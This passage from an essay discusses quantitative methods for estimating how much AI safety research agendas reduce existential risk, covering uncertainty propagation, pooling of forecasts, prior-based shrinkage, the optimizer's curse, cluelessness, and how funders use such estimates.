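Correlation changes the mean as well as the range. For two factors x and y,

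mean of xy = mean of x × mean of y + covariance of x and y

The covariance is negative when one factor tends to be high where the other is low. In the earlier example of careless developers, who create the most risk and adopt the least research, the negative covariance lowered the product of risk and adoption from 11.6% to 7.4%.

Multiplying all the lowest inputs together, and then all the highest, treats the inputs as perfectly correlated. Combined this way, Cotton-Barratt's inputs for early and late AI gave results from 0.12 to 153, a range of about 1,300-fold. If the inputs varied independently, the comparable range would be only about 70-fold.

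### Which input would change the choice

The simplest test varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their best guesses. Suppose a rival team working on the same threat would avert 10% × 1 point × 80% × 25%, or 200 microdooms. All the ranges in the table are invented.

| Input varied | Range | Team averts | Rival averts | Rival overtakes if the input is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk, shared by both | 2% to 50% | 60 to 1,500 | 40 to 1,000 | never |
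| Team's rise in success probability | 1 to 4 points | 150 to 600 | 200 | below 1.3 points |
| Team's adoption probability | 35% to 70% | 210 to 420 | 200 | below 33% |
| Team's effectiveness | 15% to 60% | 150 to 600 | 200 | below 20% |
| Rival's rise in success probability | 0.5 to 2 points | 300 | 100 to 400 | above 1.5 points |
| Rival's adoption probability | 65% to 95% | 300 | 163 to 238 | never |
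| Rival's effectiveness | 15% to 40% | 300 | 120 to 320 | above 37.5% |

The baseline risk changes the absolute figures 25-fold, by far the most of any input. But it cancels out of any comparison between two teams working against the same threat, so the team stays ahead by three to two. Four narrower inputs can each reverse the ranking, so time spent on those is more useful for choosing between these teams.

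Varying one input at a time misses combinations of changes that reverse the ranking. The team stays ahead of its rival if its adoption probability alone falls to 40%, or if its effectiveness alone falls to 24%. If both fall that far, the team averts only 192 microdooms, fewer than its rival.

Monte Carlo simulation, which Rethink Priorities' model uses, covers such combinations because it varies every input at once. If the inputs are independent and lognormal, and the table gives their 90% ranges, the team beats the rival in about 70% of simulations, even though each team's own value varies by a factor of roughly 40 or more. Each simulation must use one random baseline for both teams. With separate baselines, some simulations would compare one team in a dangerous world with the other in a safe one, and the team would win only about 60% of the time.

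Analysts can also measure how much each input contributes to the total uncertainty. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks by comparing the simulated distribution of total risk with the distribution when one factor is fixed. All four kinds of factor contributed to a similar degree, so most of the uncertainty would have remained even with better data on any one of them.

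Analysts must decide separately how much of this uncertainty to show a decision-maker. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends a series of increasingly thorough levels of analysis that Paté-Cornell described in 1996. At Level 1, analysts only identify the worst case. At Level 5, they present a family of curves that show the probability of each amount of harm and how confident they are in those probabilities.

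### "Dissolving" AI risk

Carlsmith multiplied single best guesses for his six premises and got 5%. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), Bates replaced the single guesses in this kind of model with distributions and got a headline figure of 1.6%.

The method comes from Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018). *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* examines why humanity sees no sign of other civilisations. Multiplying best guesses for steps such as the origin of life suggests that there should be many. When the paper includes realistic uncertainty about each step, it finds a substantial probability that the observable universe contains no other intelligent life. The average can be high even when "none" is quite likely. If a coin toss decided between a billion civilisations and none, the average would be half a billion, but there would still be a 50% chance of none.

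Bates asked 42 readers of forums where people discuss AI risk to estimate the probability of each step towards a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, assuming that advanced AI is invented. Each of 5,000 simulations then picked one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied these answers to get the overall risk. The risk was below 3% in just over half of the simulations and 50% or more in about 5% of them.

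The 1.6% comes from averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting the result back into a probability, a method known as the geometric mean of odds. Other ways of pooling the same survey responses give very different figures.

| Method | Risk |
|---|---|
| Pool the odds for each step, then multiply the steps | 18.7% |
| Mix respondents' answers at random, then take the mean | 9.65% |
| Mix respondents' answers at random, then take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |
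| Keep each respondent's answers together, then take the mean | 17.3% |
| Keep each respondent's answers together, then take the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |

Several commenters objected that anyone who has to act should use the arithmetic mean of the probabilities. One imagined a gamble that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss, where the chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The overall chance is 25%, so the gamble gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9%, which would imply an average loss of about $11.

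Another commenter pointed out that the mean doesn't require a simulation. Multiplying the average answers to the questions gives 9.74%, almost the same as the simulated 9.65%. The distributions therefore had no effect on the mean, and the further drop to 1.6% came from the choice of summary statistic.

Mixing the answers also treats a person's views on the six steps as unrelated. Suppose one expert gives 10% for every step and another gives 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Drawing each step's answer from either expert at random gives a mean of only 2.6%, because most draws combine 10% for some steps with 99% for others. Bates called this the strongest argument against the method. In the survey, keeping each person's answers together nearly doubled the mean, to 17.3%.

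Some evidence favours using the geometric mean of odds to combine forecasts. On 856 resolved questions from a forecasting site, it had a slightly lower error score than the ordinary mean, 0.116 against 0.122. But the forecaster who recommends it as a default uses the ordinary mean for models with mutually exclusive assumptions. The geometric mean is also sensitive to extreme answers. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the 1.6% rose to about 7%.

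The essay won a $25,000 third prize from Open Philanthropy, though Schukraft, in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, cautions that the judges didn't endorse every argument in the winning entries. Bates cared less about the 1.6% than about the spread of results, which shows how much informed people disagree about the risk. But the mean is the right summary for estimating an agenda's value. An agenda that removes 1% of this risk averts 160 microdooms if the risk is 1.6%, but 1,730 if it is 17.3%.

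### Rebuilding Carlsmith's argument in software

A group of modellers later rebuilt Carlsmith's argument in Analytica, a program that shows a model as a diagram with sliders for its inputs. They fitted a distribution to his reviewers' answers for each premise. Under the resulting model, one expert in ten would put the risk of existential catastrophe above 17%, and one in twenty above 27%.

They then started from Carlsmith's 5% estimate and steadily widened the uncertainty around every premise. The median fell to about 0.75%, but the mean fell only slightly, and it fell at all only because they had kept each premise's median fixed instead of its mean.

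The fall in the median also depends on how a modeller sets up the argument. Suppose two steps are each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. If catastrophe requires both steps, its mean probability is 25% and its median is 9%. If survival requires both, the mean probability of catastrophe is 75% and the median is 91%. Judged by the median, greater uncertainty makes catastrophe seem less likely in the first model and more likely in the second, but it doesn't change the mean in either.

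Simulating different inputs doesn't test whether the steps themselves are right. At a workshop on the software model, participants thought that Carlsmith's premise about $1 trillion of damage fitted some takeovers badly, such as a quiet coup through manipulation and economic pressure. They also wanted to split his premise about alignment in two, because some deployed systems may be safe even if safe systems are difficult to build. In another essay, the estimated risk fell by about a third when a single structural assumption was changed so that either the solution to alignment or the catastrophe could come first.

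The modellers tried to allow for such errors by adding broader arguments, such as the poor record of past predictions of doom, which users can weigh against Carlsmith's steps. They also hoped that models like theirs would help people estimate the value of policies, but the published version calculates only the probability of catastrophe. Someone who wants to test a policy has to decide which sliders to move and how far.

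### When the sign depends on a guess

GiveWell's 2015 blog post *Differential technological development* examined whether faster AI development would raise or lower the risk of extinction. Earlier AI leaves less time to prepare for its dangers, but if it is safe, it might protect humanity from other threats sooner.

The model's inputs came from a 2008 conference on catastrophic risk. The median participant gave a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100, including 5 percentage points from advanced AI. GiveWell spread the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 and assumed that safe AI would make those other risks negligible. Getting AI a year sooner removes 14 ÷ 85, or about 0.16 points, of other risk. Acceleration therefore makes the world safer unless losing a year of preparation raises the risk from AI by more than that amount, or 3.3% of the original 5 points.

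Nobody knew how much a year of preparation was worth, and the post reports finding no simple and reasonable way to model it. As an illustration, the post supposes that 20 more years of research would halve the risk from AI. Each year is then worth 0.125 points, and acceleration is slightly beneficial. If ten years were enough to halve the risk, each year would be worth 0.25 points and acceleration would be harmful. The break-even point is about 15 years, and no evidence could distinguish 10 years from 20.

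The relative size of the risks matters just as much. One commenter thought AI was about ten times as dangerous as everything else combined. On that estimate, acceleration by a year is harmful if it raises the risk from AI by even 0.12% of its original value. For comparison, halving the risk over 20 years means a reduction of about 2.5% of the original value a year.

GiveWell acknowledged that the even spread over the century was unrealistic. For instance, if AI would arrive in 2050 and another dangerous technology in 2060, getting AI even sooner would not reduce the risk from the other technology.

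But the choice doesn't always depend on whether an effect raises or lowers the risk. With the conference's figures, an agenda that brings AI forward by a week lowers the risk by about 8 microdooms if preparation takes 20 years to halve the danger, and raises it by about 16 if preparation takes ten. If the agenda averts 300 microdooms in other ways, it is worth supporting in both cases.

### What it is worth to find out more

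Research on an uncertain input is worth doing only if some possible answer would change the choice. Its value is how much knowing the answer before choosing would improve the outcome on average.

Suppose a funder can afford either the team that averts 300 microdooms or its rival, which averts 200, and that both cost the same. The rival's effectiveness of 25% is really an average. There is an 80% chance that it is 12.5%, in which case the rival averts 100 microdooms, and a 20% chance that it is 75%, in which case it averts 600. Without more information, the funder should choose the team. If a study could settle the rival's effectiveness first, the expected result would be

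80% × 300 + 20% × 600 = 360 microdooms

The study is therefore worth up to 60 microdooms, or about $3.2 million at NunoSempere's threshold.

Real studies are less reliable. If this one gave the right answer only 80% of the time, an encouraging result would raise the chance of high effectiveness from 20% to 50%, and the rival's expected value from 200 to 350 microdooms. The funder would then switch to the rival and gain 50 microdooms. But encouraging results would come only 32% of the time, so the study would be worth 16 microdooms, or about $860,000. If each month of delay reduced the grant's value by 2%, or about 6 microdooms, a three-month study would do more harm than good.

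A study of the baseline risk would be worth nothing to this funder. Suppose the 10% is also an average, with a five in six chance that the risk is 2% and a one in six chance that it is 50%. The team is the better choice at either level, so the funder would make the same grant whatever the study found.

Bates urged funders to put far more effort into finding out whether the world is low-risk or high-risk, especially by studying whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take over. That advice suits a funder who could also spend the money outside AI safety. Suppose a pandemic project with the same cost would avert 150 microdooms whatever the risk from AI. If the baseline turned out to be 2%, the team would avert only 60, so the funder would avert 90 more by supporting the pandemic project. There is a five in six chance that the baseline is 2%, so the same study of the baseline is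 now worth 75 microdooms, or about $4 million.

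## Whether the numbers guide choices or give false precision

The calculations so far take the estimator's probabilities as given. Some critics think the results need a large correction before anyone acts on them. Others think no correction would justify a funder using them to rank agendas.

### Shrinking a weak estimate

Karnofsky made an influential version of the first complaint in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He objected to donors who multiply a string of guesses and treat the product as the expected value because they think it is as likely to be too low as too high. In one of his examples, one restaurant has three reviews averaging 5 stars and another has 200 reviews averaging 4.75, and most people would rightly trust the second.

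BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, applies this caution by adding ten imaginary reviews with the average rating to each beer's real ones. That average was 3.66 when Karnofsky wrote, so a beer with three five-star reviews would score 3.97, and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 would score 4.70.

An estimate of a project's value doesn't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky used spreads instead. The estimator starts with a prior, which is a belief about how good projects of this kind usually are, and then combines it with the new estimate. If both follow bell curves, the best combined figure is an average of the two, in which the new estimate gets a weight of

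1 ÷ (1 + (spread of the estimate's error ÷ spread of the prior)²)

Research agendas probably differ by multiples, so the calculation should use logarithms. Suppose the logarithm of the estimate's error has twice the standard deviation of the prior. The weight is then 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.2, and an agenda that seems 100 times as good as a typical one is worth

100^0.2 = 2.5 times as much as a typical one

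| Error spread ÷ prior spread | Weight on the estimate | "100 times typical" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 40 times |
| 1 | 0.5 | 10 times |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2.5 times |
| 4 | 0.06 | 1.3 times |

An error of that size can easily occur. When four independent factors each had a tenfold range, their product had a logarithmic standard deviation of 1.40. If the true values of agendas also have a tenfold range, the prior's standard deviation is 0.70, and the ratio of the product's standard deviation to the prior's is exactly two.

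Shrinking estimates toward the prior can also change how agendas rank. A well-studied agenda might seem five times as good as a typical one, with an error half as wide as the prior. Its estimate shrinks to 3.6 times, which is higher than the shrunken estimate for the agenda that seemed 100 times as good.

Combining an estimate with a prior discounts extravagant claims the most. Suppose the prior has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and someone estimates a value of X with an error whose standard deviation is also X. The combined estimate is X ÷ (X² + 1), which is 0.4 when X is 2 but only about 0.01 when X is 100. Karnofsky used this result against "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger threatens an unimaginable number of people unless he gets a few dollars. Someone who simply multiplies the tiny probability that the threat is real by a large enough number of victims would conclude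 that they should pay.

The prior is the weak point. Karnofsky recalled that when BeerAdvocate weakened its prior, lesser-known beers overtook the mainstream favourites. The prior for an alignment agenda could be based on other alignment agendas, all work on existential risk or charitable projects in general, and nobody has measured the average for any of these groups. Karnofsky concluded that people can rarely make the adjustment well with an explicit formula and should rely partly on intuition.

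### Dickens's spreadsheet

Michael Dickens accepted the criticism but not the conclusion. His *A Complete Quantitative Model for Cause Selection* presents a spreadsheet in which the user enters an 80% range for each input. The spreadsheet calculates an estimate and its uncertainty, then combines them with a lognormal prior to shrink the estimate. One unit of value is the direct benefit of giving to GiveDirectly, a charity that transfers cash to poor people.

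Dickens's initial estimate for AI safety research was about 100 times his estimate for animal advocacy. But it was also much more uncertain, so it shrank more when he combined it with his prior, leaving AI safety at 10,000 units and animal advocacy at 20,000. AI safety came out ahead only when he widened the prior's standard deviation to three orders of magnitude, which he considered far too large. He had previously favoured AI safety, and he wrote that it would be silly to build the model and then not change his mind.

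So Karnofsky was right that reliability can outweigh a hundredfold lead. But AI safety still looked 10,000 times as good as the direct effects of cash transfers, or 119 times as good when Dickens gave every cause a prior centred on cash transfers. A donor who shrinks estimates by formula may therefore still favour causes very different from the familiar, well-tested charities that Karnofsky preferred. The results also depend on the shape of the prior, since a Pareto distribution, which Dickens thought was the second most plausible choice, shrinks high but uncertain estimates much less.

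His most striking result was a score of 100,000 units for persuading AI researchers to care about animals. In June 2016 he reported that an arithmetic error had put the unadjusted estimate off by several orders of magnitude. After the correction, the idea looked slightly worse than AI safety research. Shrinking the estimate had not protected against the error, because the formula accounts only for the uncertainty that the estimator enters.

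### One chain or many considerations

Karnofsky broadened his argument in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). In sequence thinking, someone breaks a decision into a chain of questions, makes a best guess at each and accepts whatever the guesses imply. In cluster thinking, they reach a conclusion from each of several perspectives and give more weight to the perspectives they trust.

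The formula for expected risk reduction is an example of sequence thinking, which reaches a conclusion through a single chain of reasoning. A cluster thinker would treat the formula's result as one consideration about an agenda, alongside expert opinion, the record of similar programmes and the quality of the team, and would limit its influence however large it was. If a shaky argument implies that one cause is 100,000 times as good as another, Karnofsky gives the argument no more weight than if it implied that the cause was ten times as good.

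Karnofsky believes cluster thinking leads to better decisions, partly because one bad estimate can ruin a chain of reasoning. The economist Robin Hanson justified paying to have his body frozen after death with ten propositions, each of which he considered 50–80% likely. If one of them has a probability of one in 100,000, or if he left out an equally unlikely necessary condition, his answer is badly wrong. Karnofsky also points out that successful forecasting systems usually combine several models and stop any single one from dominating.

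The strength of this argument depends on how independent the considerations are. Suppose five considerations each favour the better of two agendas 70% of the time. If they are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time, which beats a single chain of reasoning that is right 75% of the time. If all five rest on the same opinion, the majority is right only 70% of the time, which is worse than the single chain. Alignment is a small field in which people read the same essays and hear about projects from one another, so five favourable opinions may amount to only one or two independent ones.

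Limiting the influence of large numbers also has a drawback, because some large differences are real. Karnofsky admits that his method can give "Charity A seems better run" as much weight as "Charity B's goal is 200 billion times as important". He also thinks the world needs more sequence thinking, since explicit chains of reasoning lead to new ideas and a deeper understanding of a subject. In his own work, he used sequence thinking to investigate and cluster thinking to make the final choice.

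### Why the best-looking agenda disappoints

Even if every estimate on a list is unbiased, the highest one is probably too high. An option usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because its estimate errs upward. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

When three options are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With 30 options, it is too high by about two, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Suppose a funder estimates 30 agendas that would each avert 300 microdooms, and the errors have the same logarithmic standard deviation as before, 1.40. The best-looking agenda will typically seem about e^(2 × 1.40), or 16, times as good as it is, so the funder will expect it to avert nearly 5,000 microdooms instead of 300.

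The funder in this example loses nothing by choosing the top agenda, since all 30 are equal. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the curse is expecting too much, not choosing badly. But picking the highest estimate can be a bad choice when some estimates are much less reliable than others.

In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated 30 charitable projects whose true effects all had the same spread. Half were well-studied, with errors in their estimates half as wide as that spread, and half were speculative, with errors twice as wide. A donor who picked the highest estimate chose a speculative project 93% of the time, though the best well-studied project was usually the better choice. Always picking the top well-studied project saved nearly twice as many lives as picking the highest estimate. When the donor first multiplied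 the estimates by the weights from Karnofsky's formula, 0.8 for well-studied projects and 0.2 for speculative ones, they chose correctly between the two kinds about 75% of the time.

Smith and Winkler recommend the same kind of shrinking as a general remedy. It works perfectly in the simulation because its author knows both spreads, but people making real estimates don't know either, as titotal acknowledges. They may also correct too much if their estimates share errors. Estimates for agendas against the same threat share any error in the baseline risk. In the example with 30 agendas, removing this shared factor lowers the exaggeration from about 16 times to 11.

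GiveWell doesn't explicitly correct for the curse, though it says that closely scrutinizing its top charities reduces the problem. It also discounts some weak evidence directly. Most of the estimated benefit of treating children for intestinal worms depends on follow-ups to one experiment, and GiveWell multiplies the measured effect by 0.13. No comparable experiment exists for most alignment agendas, so a funder who wanted to apply such a discount would have to guess its size.

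Better evidence would help more than discounting the estimates. In a follow-up simulation, cutting the error from twice the true spread to half of it raised the lives actually saved by the chosen project from 85 to 181 per million dollars.

### Long products that come out too low

Yudkowsky makes nearly the opposite complaint, that multiplying many probabilities gives estimates that are too low. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* uses a forecast by Nate Silver as an example. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 75%.

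The gap between 25% and 75% is better evidence that Silver's 2% was a mistake than Trump's eventual victory is, because unlikely things sometimes happen. A candidate who had survived four stages was obviously stronger than Silver had thought in August, and Silver's figures for the last two stages should have allowed for that. Trump also won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the contested convention that Silver had listed as the sixth.

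A third cause of low answers is that people avoid extreme probabilities. Someone might give an agenda a 30% chance of success when asked directly. If the question is split into five steps and they answer 70% to each, the product is 17%, and with ten steps it is 3%. To reach 30% with ten steps, they would have to answer 89% to each, which may feel overconfident.

An estimate of research success is vulnerable to all three problems. In the invented example of iterated amplification, multiplying the probabilities of five conditions gave 3.4%. But if the method were too expensive for companies, a government might subsidise it. If it stopped working at some level of capability, researchers might change it or use what they had built for something else. A condition belongs in the product only if the agenda would fail without it, and each later probability has to assume that the earlier steps went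 well.

The four main factors of the formula pass that test, since an agenda averts nothing if any of them is zero. Yudkowsky advises people to abandon the method, but anyone who guesses an agenda's value directly still relies on all four. His criticism is a good reason to keep the list short and to guess the chance of research success as a whole before splitting it up. If the direct guess is 30% and the product of its parts is 3%, at least one of the two estimates is wrong.

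Karnofsky expects chains to produce estimates that are too high, because people forget necessary steps or are too optimistic about the ones they include. He and Yudkowsky can both be right, since an enthusiast for an agenda is likely to leave out steps and a sceptic is likely to add unnecessary ones. It therefore helps to know who listed the steps.

### When no precise number is justified

Shrinking and averaging still produce a single number. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that people who want to do the most good for everyone, however distant, can't justify one. *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) traces this predicament, which philosophers call cluelessness, to consequences that nobody has thought of and others that people understand only vaguely. For example, "misaligned AI takes over" includes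 futures in which the AI leaves humanity 1% of the reachable universe and futures in which it leaves nothing. One person might consider the first kind four times as likely as the second, another might think the reverse, and neither has evidence that settles the disagreement.

DiGiovanni therefore represents beliefs by a set of probability distributions. One option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set. Otherwise the two are incomparable, which is different from being equally good.

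His worked example is AI control, with numbers that he describes as "pulled out of thin air". Suppose control research lowers the chance that a rogue AI determines the future by 2 percentage points. It raises the chance that benevolent humans do so by 1 point, that malevolent humans do by 0.1 points, and that something else happens by 0.9 points. If these futures have values of 0.7, 2, −0.2 and 0, the research is worth

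−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2 + 0.001 × (−0.2) + 0.009 × 0 = +0.0058

If the future under benevolent humans is worth 0.2 instead of 2, the total becomes −0.0122. In a second example, the result falls from +0.0005 to −0.0045 if the research makes a rogue AI half a point more likely instead of half a point less likely, and the probabilities of the other futures change to offset this. DiGiovanni sees no principled way to choose between such inputs or to average them.

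The two examples affect an estimate in microdooms differently. The first reverses the answer only if a future run by benevolent humans would be worse than one run by a rogue AI, which anyone who counts an AI takeover as a catastrophe has already rejected. The second is the familiar worry that research may backfire, which applies fully to microdooms.

Imprecise probabilities can also leave a ranking intact. In the previous section's example, the team stayed ahead of its rival at every baseline risk, although the ranges of their results overlapped almost completely. The team therefore ranks higher even under DiGiovanni's strict rule. If the baseline is instead fixed at 10% and the team's adoption probability is anywhere from 30% to 70%, the team averts 180 to 420 microdooms and the rival averts 200, so neither ranks higher under the rule.

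In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) answers objections from many philosophers and researchers. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill doubt that any reasonable range of beliefs is wide enough to undermine the case for reducing AI risk. DiGiovanni thinks they underestimate how often such work could do harm. Others say that unknown good and bad effects should cancel out. He replies that not knowing whether the effects are good or bad overall is no reason to think they balance exactly, and that each newly discovered effect should change people's expectations about the rest.

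Another objection is that people have to choose something. DiGiovanni agrees, but says this doesn't give them a reason to choose one option over another. Some critics argue that intuitions about what helps are at least slightly better than chance, which would be enough to rank any two options. He answers that people notice some kinds of consequences more easily than others, and that nobody knows how to weigh this bias against people's modest success at near-term forecasting.

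The most practical reply is that people already make good decisions without knowing all the consequences. In a discussion below Tremlett and Aldred's *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (2026), one critic argued that precise estimates have worked well in short-term decisions and that nothing changes in principle over longer horizons. DiGiovanni thinks longer horizons are different because people understand the far future much less well and have repeatedly found considerations that reverse their conclusions. Both points are relevant to an alignment estimate, because forecasters can learn from experience how likely a team is to finish a tool or a company is to use it, but they get no such feedback about whether the tool will prevent a catastrophe.

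DiGiovanni's rule may be too strict, since it blocks a ranking that holds under every distribution but one. A prize-winning essay in the competition proposed measuring how strongly a set of beliefs favours an option. One suggested score divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. For the team and its rival in the last example, that is (300 − 200) ÷ 120, or 0.83, where a score of 1 means the ranges only just touch. The judges liked the idea of measuring this by degree, but one objected that the ends of such ranges are hopelessly vague.

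The competition received 76 essays. The judges, including DiGiovanni, awarded the ordinary prizes but not the prize of up to $50,000 reserved for an entry that significantly changed the debate.

His conclusion is also limited to people who try to weigh all consequences for everyone, and he accepts that other values can still guide them. A funder who mainly wants to prevent people alive today from dying in an AI catastrophe has far fewer unknowns to consider.

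### What people gain from writing the numbers down

Giving up on numbers wouldn't remove most of these problems. Someone who ranks 30 agendas by gut feeling is still likely to choose one they have overrated, and titotal expects the curse to be worse in that case. An unstated probability can be just as arbitrary as a stated one, and it is harder for others to challenge.

Explicit numbers let other people find mistakes. A consultant noticed that some of the results in Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper were wrong, and their *Correction* (2007) corrected them. When the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, more than twice the 0.22 originally published.

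Something similar happened in September 2025, after Dickens published a rough model of AnimalHarmBench, a project meant to improve how AI systems treat animals. Someone who knew the project's finances replied that it had cost roughly $30,000, about a tenth of what Dickens had assumed. That makes the project about ten times as cost-effective if the rest of the model is unchanged. Nobody could have made that correction if Dickens had written only that the project looked promising.

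Numbers also make people notice scale. Someone may feel equally pleased about averting 3 microdooms and 300, but a calculation shows that the second is a hundred times better. When two people disagree about an agenda, they can compare their inputs to see whether they disagree about the research or about the companies that would have to use it.

These advantages don't require the final figure to be accurate. Karnofsky judged that GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates had probably done more good by making its staff examine and debate their views than by showing that some of its top charities were better than others.

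### How funders use the estimates

Trazzi (2025), in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, asked for public estimates of how much particular AI safety organisations reduce risk. As an example, he suggested that giving an organisation $10 million might lower extinction risk by 0.01–0.1%. If those are percentage points, the cost is $10,000 to $100,000 per microdoom, a range that includes NunoSempere's maximum price of $54,000.

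Dickens answered that nobody could produce such figures with anywhere near GiveWell's rigour. He said a rough estimate was possible, but readers would disagree about the inputs, and different inputs would radically change the result. He still thought people should make more of these estimates. He first wrote that nobody had made any, but corrected himself after another participant pointed to NunoSempere's 2021 work.

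People with grantmaking experience described further obstacles. Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and had previously worked at GiveWell, said that, in her personal view, estimates go out of date too quickly. A line of research can come in and out of fashion within a few years, whereas one health study that GiveWell uses took eight years from start to publication. She also thought few small and medium-sized donors would act on the results. A staff member at Manifund, a platform for funding projects, added that publishing criticism is uncomfortable in such a close-knit field. He also thought large funders have little to gain from publishing their analyses.

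Some funders use estimates privately. A staff member at Longview Philanthropy, which advises people who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, wrote that Longview uses cost-effectiveness estimates when looking for the best opportunities, though its method differs from GiveWell's. He didn't say how much the estimates affect its decisions. Macroscopic Ventures, which paid for the competition on cluelessness, said the arguments could in principle influence its funding priorities but that the bar for this was high.

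Manifund had planned to publish rudimentary results of its own. By April 2026 one of its staff had co-written an analysis of AI safety channels on YouTube, and the organisation was not preparing any others. A YouTube channel's audience is much easier to measure than an alignment agenda's effect on risk.

There is little evidence that estimates change decisions. The clearest case is Dickens, who reversed his own ranking of AI safety and animal advocacy and said he would use the model to decide where to donate. He had built the model himself, and he was choosing between causes. Longview's use of estimates may well have affected grants for alignment research, but its staff member gave no example.

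There is even less evidence about accuracy. GiveWell later recognised that its cost-per-life figures from 2006 and 2007 had been too optimistic, but nobody can check an agenda's microdooms in the same way. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda suggested a more modest approach, which is to state assumptions about the world and then estimate the effect of an extra million dollars if they are true. Funders could at least check the early steps of such an estimate. For instance, before making a grant, they could record how likely they think it is that the team will finish a working tool within two years and that a major developer will use it.
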